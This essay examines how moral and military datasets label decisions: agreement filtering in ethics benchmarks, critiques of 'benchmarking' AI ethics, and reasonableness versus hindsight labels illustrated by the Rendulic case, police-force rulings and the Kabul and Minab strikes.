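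Some of the Norm Bank came from ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 scenarios. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, wanted clear-cut examples, so they avoided subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Crowdworkers relabelled each example, and the researchers discarded examples with low agreement. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

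Some labels in the ETHICS dataset are weaker judgements than they seem. In the part on justice, a justification is labelled "reasonable" if annotators can easily imagine an ordinary reasonable person giving it, and "unreasonable" if they can't. A justification can therefore be labelled "reasonable" and still be bad.

Both datasets are still in use, for example in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, warns that its labels don't necessarily show which actions are morally correct.

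### Removing cases and removing dissenters

Hendrycks and colleagues kept disputed cases out of their main dataset. They collected about 1,000 contentious stories separately and tested whether models were less certain about these than about the clear ones. Three models, all now long outdated, scored between 56% and 69% on a measure where chance is 50%, so they were poor at recognising disputed cases.

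Scherrer and colleagues kept both clear and ambiguous scenarios and labelled them separately. GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios meant to be clear. After removing duplicates, the researchers asked three annotators about each and kept the 687 in which a majority thought one action clearly preferable. For the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, they wrote 100 examples themselves, had another model produce more, and reviewed the results. They report no comparable check by annotators that these scenarios were ambiguous. The "high-ambiguity" label also covers different problems. People disagree about the dying mother's case because they weigh mercy and the duty not to kill differently, but the scenario also omits facts that might change their answers, such as whether doctors could relieve her pain.

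Researchers can also increase agreement by removing individual judgements instead of whole cases. In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked five people to judge whether an action was wrong, acceptable or impossible in a pictured situation, and to explain why. Another worker then reviewed each explanation, and the researchers discarded the judgement if the reviewer marked "I do not agree". This was meant to remove explanations that made no sense, such as that reading while driving is fine because reading is always great. But a reviewer might also choose "I do not agree" because she holds a different moral view. If four people answer "wrong" and a reviewer rejects the fifth person's "acceptable", the remaining labels will be unanimous even though the annotators disagreed.

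Han and colleagues then sorted the situations by how many different answers remained. There was one answer for 934 situations and two for 1,049. They left the other 230, which had all three answers, out of the evaluation. In the two-answer group, a model was marked right if it matched either answer, so random guessing scored 67%. Even without a reviewer, five matching answers are weak evidence of consensus. If a fifth of the population disagrees with the majority, five randomly chosen people will still all agree about a third of the time (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.33).

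### Reasonable actions and kinds of norm

Sometimes people disagree with a stored label only because the label is bad. *NoRA* includes an audit of EgoNormia, a dataset of first-person videos in which a model chooses the best next action from a list. People often disagreed with the stored answers, mainly because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In a lawn-mowing video, for example, the stored answer was about a later clean-up and left out the immediate dangers of mowing. A critic can challenge that label without a theory of moral truth by pointing to what its writer overlooked.

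*NoRA*'s annotators may list several reasonable actions, and the benchmark doesn't treat any annotation as the only correct one. When two people annotated the same 20 videos, agreement was 0.81 on the candidate actions but only 0.61 on which one to choose. "Reasonable" may therefore be a more dependable label than "best", although 20 videos are a small sample.

A label such as "wrong" can also cover different kinds of norm. The Delphi model labelled throwing a metal ball dangerous, mowing the lawn late at night rude, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Only the last is clearly a moral judgement, but a dataset that reduces its labels to "positive" and "negative" may put all three in the same class.

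In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) separated moral judgements from those about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. They wrote pairs of short phrases, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, in which one version is better by a particular standard. Five annotators, who didn't know the intended standard, rated how much each pair concerned morality and each of the other four standards. The researchers kept the 227 of 242 pairs for which at least four annotators chose the intended version as better and at least four identified the intended standard. On a scale from 0 to 3, the mean moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the others. People can therefore tell moral judgements from the other kinds, at least in short phrases written to be clear.

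In 14 language models, the components that most affected moral verdicts were about as important for verdicts on manners or prudence. Yet when asked which standard applied to a pair, the models favoured the annotators' standard 81% to 92% of the time. A dataset of moral verdicts should therefore record the standard in its own field, because it can't be inferred from the verdict alone.

### LaCroix and Luccioni's argument

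LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark that measures how ethical an AI system is. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. A benchmark compares a model's answers with a ground truth.
2. An ethics benchmark therefore needs moral facts, and its builders need a way to know them.
3. Philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist. Expressivists like Ayer think moral claims can't be true or false, and error theorists think all of them are false.
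4. If there are no moral facts, a model's answers can't be compared with any ground truth.
5. Researchers who build such a benchmark are thus taking a disputed theory for granted.

These steps show that the builders need to give an argument, but not that their project is impossible. To show that it is impossible, LaCroix and Luccioni would have to show that moral realism is false, and they deliberately take no side on that question. They add that a benchmark would fail even if moral facts existed, because systems encounter rare situations that no dataset covers. But the same is true of driving and medical diagnosis. Because of rare cases, a good score shouldn't be treated as a guarantee, but it can still be informative about ordinary cases.

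Step 4 also needs more support. On a relativist or constructivist view, a moral label can be correct without the kind of fact that realists believe in. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves recommend talking about values instead of ethics, and stating whose values they are. A label such as "most adults in this country disapprove" has a ground truth that a good survey can find.

Objections to using moral judgements as labels are most convincing when survey data is presented as moral truth. The Moral Machine, an online game, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The answers record what people say they prefer, so an engineer who scores a car's software against them assumes, without argument, that the car ought to follow those preferences. Dilemmas make the problem worse because philosophers design them to bring moral theories into conflict, not to have an agreed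 answer.

### Clear cases

The best reply to LaCroix and Luccioni begins with cases instead of theories. In one of Scherrer and colleagues' low-ambiguity scenarios, a driver approaching a pedestrian crossing the street can either wait or accelerate and hit him. Accelerating is wrong, and most people have better grounds for believing that than for accepting any metaethical theory. Supporters of all four theories in the table could label accelerating "wrong", though each would explain the label differently. An error theorist could not, but would presumably still want the driver to wait.

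Testing models on such cases can reveal real faults. In one scenario, a card player could secretly deal himself better cards from the bottom of the deck, and the answers from at least 7 of the 28 models strongly favored doing so.

As in law, disagreement about harder cases doesn't by itself show that they have no correct answer. That conclusion needs a further premise, for example that people would still disagree after reasoning carefully with full information, and that they would agree under those conditions if there were a correct answer. The first part may be true of assisted dying, but it is hard to establish because real disputes rarely meet those conditions. The second part begs the question against a moral realist, who can accept that people might fail to find some truths even then.

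Agreement does not make a case clear. A survey of slave owners could easily have passed a 95% agreement threshold for labelling slavery "not wrong", because it would have left out the people with the strongest objection. Hendrycks and colleagues found that annotators in India matched 93.9% of the labels that English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain had given for everyday moral judgements. This is some evidence that the labels don't merely reflect a local prejudice, but people in different countries can share a prejudice. A builder who calls a case clear should be able to give reasons for the label and check that the people affected have had a say.

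Clear cases are also little help in scoring answers to disputed ones. In the case of the dying mother, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 were all far more likely to choose refusing to help than helping. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that these models agree so often because their developers trained them on human preferences. If so, the models' answers are not independent, and their agreement is little evidence that assisting is wrong.

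## Judging by what was known at the time or by what proved true

A commander may order an attack on a building because strong evidence suggests it is an ammunition depot, then learn that it was a bakery. An annotator who labels the case a year later could write "military objective", because the evidence supported it, or "civilian object", because the building was one. The first is a reasonableness label, which records whether a classification was justified on the evidence at the time of the decision. The second is a hindsight label, which records what later evidence showed to be true. Both can be correct, so a guideline has to specify which one annotators should give.

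### The Rendulic case

In the autumn of 1944, General Lothar Rendulic's German army retreated from Finland into Norway with Soviet troops behind it. He expected them to pursue him, so his men evacuated the province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, roads, bridges and ports. The Soviet troops did not follow as far as he expected. After the war, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him for wanton destruction, among other charges.

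The United Nations War Crimes Commission's law report *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reprints the tribunal's reasoning. The judges accepted that the danger had not in fact existed, but held that they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Rendulic knew that the Soviet army had excellent troops, two or three land routes, and ships that could land men behind his lines. He had just lost his four best mountain divisions, about half his strength, and the cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. In February 1948 the tribunal acquitted him of this charge but convicted him of others.

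The judges tested whether Rendulic had honestly believed the destruction was necessary, and whether the conditions he knew of were enough to support that belief. A commander who burns a town because of a wild rumour might pass the first test but fail the second. Annotators can apply the second more easily, because they can read the reports a general received but can rarely tell whether he was sincere.

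The same judges did not excuse ignorance that a commander could have avoided. When other defendants claimed not to have known about killings in the territories they governed, the tribunal answered that a commanding general who receives incomplete reports must demand better ones, and that he can't use his own failure to do so as a defence. This passage concerns control of occupied territory, so it doesn't directly set a standard for choosing targets. But it suggests that Rendulic's ignorance counted in his favour because the cold and the short days had limited what he could find out.

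### Reasonable commanders and police officers

The modern law of war relies mainly on the second test. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that commanders have to decide using the information from all sources that is reasonably available to them at the time. Several other states have made similar declarations. In 2003 an international tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. The tribunal assessed whether an attack was disproportionate by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. Lawyers often call this imagined person the reasonable commander, who has the same sources and deadlines as the real commander and reads the reports carefully.

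American courts judge the use of force by police in a similar way. In 1984 Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, to buy orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in. Officers handcuffed Graham, who suffered a broken foot in the encounter, and released him after learning that nothing had happened in the shop. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges must assess such force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight and regardless of the officer's motives. The Court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether these officers had acted reasonably.

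*Barnes v. Felix* (2025) concerned how far back courts should look when judging a police officer's use of force. In 2016 an officer, Roberto Felix, stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls on a rental car. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill, started shooting about two seconds later, and killed him. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that limit and required courts to consider all the circumstances, because earlier events can make an ambiguous movement seem more or less threatening. It did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating a danger counts against him.

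An annotation project can adopt the rejected test by accident. Annotators will see only an officer in danger if the clip begins when Felix lands on the doorsill. They will also learn that the stop was about tolls if the clip starts earlier, with the conversation at the roadside. Whoever edits the clips decides what evidence the annotators can use, so that person needs to know which legal test the labels should follow.

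### Evidence held, available or never sought

"What was known at the time" can refer to the evidence a decision-maker held, the evidence available to him or the evidence he should have sought. Suppose an army's file lists a warehouse as an arms depot, and the commander has read only that file. Another office has a note that a bakery moved in last year. A drone could fly over within the hour, and it would film bread vans. The probabilities here are invented:

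| Evidence that counts | Probability that the warehouse is a depot | Label if 90% is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Held: the file | 92% | justified |
| Available: the file and the note | 40% | not justified |
| Should have been sought: the file, the note and the drone video | 3% | not justified |

Judging officers only on the evidence they held is fair to a junior officer who can't order a drone flight, but it rewards a commander who avoids another office so as not to see a note kept there. Counting all available evidence fixes this, but labellers must then decide whom the evidence had to be available to, since one officer with ten minutes can't search the millions of notes a large army holds.

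The third version requires judging both whether the commander ought to have sent the drone and what it would have filmed. He has to decide whether to send it before he knows what it would show. If the only drone was protecting soldiers under fire, he may have been right to leave it there, even though it would have revealed the bakery. A commander who skips an easy check is at fault even if the warehouse turns out to be full of rockets.

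The law of targeting includes this third version, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) divides that duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law and individuating it (singling out the particular person or object). A single label of "not justified" doesn't show which part went wrong. For example, an officer might gather many reports but fail to assess their reliability by never checking how old they are.

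Sari writes mainly about autonomous weapons, which search for members of a category an operator has chosen in advance. He argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object selected, so an operator can't meet it in full when activating the weapon. By his account, the ICRC suggests that the operator must meet it in full before launch.

On Sari's view, a reasonableness label fixed at launch would omit part of the decision. An operator may have good reason to send a weapon after tanks in a valley where no civilians live, and the weapon may then select a farmer's tractor as its target. A dataset could label the launch "justified" and the selection "not justified", and record the time and evidence for each. With only one label, either the operator would be blamed for the weapon's mistake or the mistake would go unrecorded.

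### The two labels in numbers

Let *X* be the evidence at the time of a decision. Let *Y* be 1 if the person later proves to have been a fighter, and 0 if not. The reasonableness label *R* depends on the probability of *Y* given the evidence, and on a threshold *τ*:

*R* = 1 if P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) ≥ *τ*, and *R* = 0 otherwise

The threshold in this example is 0.9. The law sets no such number, and the certainty it requires varies with the circumstances. Here are two groups of 100 people, assuming that the outcomes match the probabilities exactly:

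| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being a fighter, given the evidence | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Positive reasonableness labels (*R* = 1) | 100 | 0 |
| Positive hindsight labels (*Y* = 1) | 90 | 30 |

In group A, the reasonableness standard marks all 100 people as fighters, although 10 of them prove not to be. If an army attacks the whole group, it kills 10 civilians and the file contains no error. The labels also don't show how close the evidence came to the threshold. A group with a probability of 0.91 gets the same labels as a group with 0.99, although the first group contains nine times as many civilians.

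Under the reasonableness standard, nobody in group B is labelled a fighter, although 30 people prove to be fighters. The hindsight labels identify those 30 but don't show whether anyone could have recognised them at the time. A critic who sees only those labels might blame a commander for letting 30 fighters go, even though attacking the group would have killed 70 civilians. The 70 civilians in group B also get the same hindsight label as the 10 in group A, although attacking the 10 would have been a mistake made on strong evidence and attacking the 70 would have been reckless.

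The choice also affects what a model learns. If engineers train it on *Y*, it minimises its loss by outputting the probabilities themselves, 0.9 for group A and 0.3 for group B. If they train it on *R*, its outputs approach 1 and 0. An operator may read that 1 as certainty that a man is a fighter, when it means only that the evidence meets the threshold. The *R* labels also depend on the threshold, so if the army's lawyers raise it to 0.95, all 100 positive labels in group A become negative and the engineers have to retrain the model. With a model trained on *Y*, they need only change the cut-off applied to its output.

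A model that marks everyone in group A as a fighter and nobody in group B is 100% accurate against *R*. Against *Y* it is right about 90 + 70 of the 200 people, or 80%. No model can be expected to do better with this evidence, so the 20% error doesn't show bad engineering. If a model scored 95% against *Y* in a large test, its makers should suspect that information from after the decision got into its inputs, as it did in the summaries of tribunal judgments.

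The reasonableness label still requires some hindsight, because somebody has to estimate the probability in its definition, and checking those estimates requires knowing the outcomes. Suppose assessors approve 100 attacks, each time estimating a 90% probability that the target is a fighter, and only 60 of the targets prove to be fighters. The evidence was much weaker than the assessors thought, and the cases as a group fell well short of the threshold, but the assessors would not discover this by rereading their approvals.

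### Outcomes that nobody investigates

Investigators often establish the truth only about people who were attacked, just as the clinic biopsied only suspicious moles. If an army attacks group A and spares group B, investigators may visit the attack sites and find the ten mistakes. Usually nobody investigates group B, so its 30 fighters go unrecorded. The army can then estimate how often its attacks hit the wrong person, but not how many fighters it missed. If engineers then label everyone in group B "civilian", they add 30 false labels.

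Hindsight labels may be wrong even for the people who were attacked. Suppose investigators reach only four of the ten civilians' families, and the army records the other six civilians as fighters because nobody objected. Its error rate will seem to be 4% instead of 10%. The four are more likely to have lived in a city with reporters than in a remote village, so mistakes will also seem to happen mostly in cities.

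A project should therefore leave *Y* blank for cases nobody has investigated, and try to investigate a random sample of attacks as well as the notorious ones. Captured documents may later show which of the people who were spared belonged to the armed group. Investigating those people more actively could mean watching or detaining them on little evidence.

Knowing an outcome can also distort the reasonableness label. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people rated the same decision, such as whether to operate on a patient, as better when it turned out well. This effect is called outcome bias. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who are told how an event ended overestimate how predictable the ending was. An annotator who knows that a missile killed children may find the warning signs more obvious than they were. Outcome bias may also lead her to judge a careless attack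 too leniently because it happened to hit a real depot.

Assessors should therefore judge reasonableness from the evidence file alone, before they learn the outcome. This is hardly possible for a famous case. Outcomes still matter, because a run of bad ones is a good reason to examine how an army estimates probabilities.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, US forces were looking for a second attacker who, according to their intelligence, might use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Drone crews followed one for about eight hours and saw the driver stop at a building they associated with the Islamic State, collect a bag and later, with other men, load containers. They concluded that he was preparing a bombing, and a missile hit the car in the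 courtyard of a house.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The bag held a laptop and the containers held water. The strike killed ten civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), an account of a later mistake. Seven of the ten were children. Officers first took a second explosion as evidence of a bomb in the car, but later thought a gas or fuel tank had probably caused it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous" before the military admitted the mistake on 17 September. A hindsight label entered in the first week could therefore have been wrong, so these labels need dates and sources too.

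The air force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported on the strike in November 2021. He called it an honest mistake and found no violation of law, including the law of war. He attributed it to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, although he considered the child easy to miss.

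The correct hindsight label is "civilian car". Said's findings don't quite support "justified" as the reasonableness label, even though the review found no violation of law. Confirmation bias means giving too much weight to evidence that fits what one already believes, and a reasonable observer would have corrected for it. A mistake can be unreasonable without being a crime or a violation of the law of war. A better entry would be "military review found no violation of law", with the reviewer's name, since the military was assessing its own strike.

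The three versions of the evidence also lead to different criticisms. The crews had a report about a very common car and a day of ambiguous errands. The child on the video was available evidence, but it was more relevant to whether the strike would kill civilians than to whether Ahmadi was a bomber. It is harder to judge what else the crews should have sought. Reporters learned who he was within days by talking to his family and colleagues, but the crews had hours and feared another bombing. They could perhaps have asked someone who knew the building what it was used for, though an assessor would need to know whom they could have reached that day.

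### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. According to the Los Angeles Times, they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, in The Straits Times, cites Iranian officials who also put the dead at more than 150, including around 120 schoolchildren. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) cites Iranian state media's figures of 168 children and 14 adults.

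The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the findings said officers had taken the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. As of 21 September, the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. There is therefore strong evidence for "school" as the hindsight label.

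The classification that led to the strike had probably once been correct. The school grounds belonged to the neighbouring naval base until 2015, according to a Washington Post report summarised in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026). Satellite images described by the Los Angeles Times show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. But the military's targeting data still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

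The age of a classification is evidence about whether it is still correct. Suppose, as an invented example, that 98% of an army's classifications are correct when analysts make them, and that 3% of the sites still in military use turn civilian each year. If nobody rechecks a site, the probability that its classification is still correct after *n* years is 0.98 × 0.97ⁿ. This falls below 90% in the third year and is about 72% after ten years. An officer who had only the old entry and its date would therefore have had a reason to check, even without knowing anything about a school.

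Planners may also have received explicit warnings. Three sources told CNN that officials had, for "expediency", ignored alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, even the evidence they held was a poor basis for the strike. The UN mission, by contrast, found that the United States had relied on intelligence it had not adequately verified, which suggested that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true, but an assessor who knew only one might choose a different label.

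Much more evidence was available. Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Associated Press, as quoted by The Week, reported that the school had a website and that online maps labelled it as a school. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a satellite image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, showing people in front of the walled-off building.

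The analyst's note shows why a reasonableness label has to name the person or body being judged. The American military as a whole held the note, but the officer who approved the target may never have seen it. A crew that launched a missile at approved coordinates may have had no practical way to find it. An assessor could reasonably label the crew's conduct "justified" and the military's "not justified". If the file has room for only one label, the crew may be blamed for a disconnected database, or the military may be excused for it because the crew acted in good faith.

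Seeking another look at the site would have been an obvious step. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), issued twelve days after the strike, argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The best defence is lack of time. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the order for a massive first assault had left little time to finalise targets, and US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. But this urgency differed from that in Kabul, where the crews thought a bomber was on his way. The government chose the date of this assault, and the school's classification had been out of date for years. The deadline is therefore a weak excuse for the government, though it may excuse a junior planner.

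The UN mission concluded that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly, a more serious finding than negligence, and that the strike amounted to a war crime. Its standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal trial. US officials have said that military operations comply with the law of armed conflict, and a senior administration official told the Los Angeles Times that the United States does not target civilians.

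A firm reasonableness label would require the records and interviews that show what planners saw. By late September the Pentagon had not released its report. Cohen's sources say investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but that Central Command, which carried it out, lets only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned. They also say that by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage. For now, the reasonableness label should be "provisional", and the dataset should list the conflicting accounts.

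The coordinates passed through Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps officers choose targets. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel had relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

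People had classified the school's site as a military base years before the strike, and nobody corrected the entry. If the officials are right, excessive trust in the software made the old error harder to catch. Cuts to the staff who check for civilian harm may also have made it harder. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site, though it is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error. No published evidence supports recording the cause as "AI misclassification" in an incident database.

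### Which label to use, and storing both

The best argument for reasonableness labels is that people can act only on evidence they have or can get. Punishing commanders whenever a target proves to be civilian would punish bad luck as well as carelessness and give them a reason to hide their mistakes. Under a reasonableness standard, a reckless attack is still wrong even if it happens to hit a real fighter. This makes reasonableness the better standard for discipline and for teaching soldiers how to decide.

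But labelling by reasonableness can leave a great deal of harm unrecorded. An army could label all its attacks "justified" and be right each time, even if 10% of the people it attacked were civilians. Ahmadi's family would also want him recorded as an aid worker, however reasonable the mistake was. Assessors usually belong to the organisation they are assessing and may share its assumptions. If they tend to find suspicion of young men reasonable, a model trained on their labels will learn to treat young men as suspects.

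Hindsight labels are better for training a model to recognise what people or objects are, because they let the model estimate probabilities and they expose overconfident assessors. An engineer can then leave the choice of threshold to the lawyers and commanders accountable for it. The labels are much less useful if investigators looked at only a few cases, and they can't settle legal questions such as whether an armed group's cook is a member.

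Storing both labels separates four kinds of case:

| | The classification proved true | The classification proved false |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified at the time** | a sound decision with the expected result | a reasonable mistake, as the tribunal judged Rendulic's |
| **Not justified at the time** | a careless decision that happened to be right | an avoidable mistake, as the UN mission judged the Minab strike |

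A file with only hindsight labels doesn't distinguish a careless commander who was lucky from a careful one. An army also can't count its mistakes from a file that records only whether each decision was reasonable given what was known at the time.

Each reasonableness label should record when the decision was made, which person or body it judges, and which version of the evidence the assessor used. The estimated probability and the threshold belong in separate fields, so that someone can change the threshold later. The hindsight label needs a date, a source and the option "not investigated". One person should assess reasonableness before another adds the outcome.

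This takes more work than assigning a single label, and armies may resist writing down probabilities that a prosecutor could later read. They would also have to preserve the evidence as it stood at the time of each decision. If an analyst changes a database entry from "Revolutionary Guard facility" to "school" after a strike and keeps no copy of the old entry, the database becomes more accurate, but nobody can use it to check what the planners saw.
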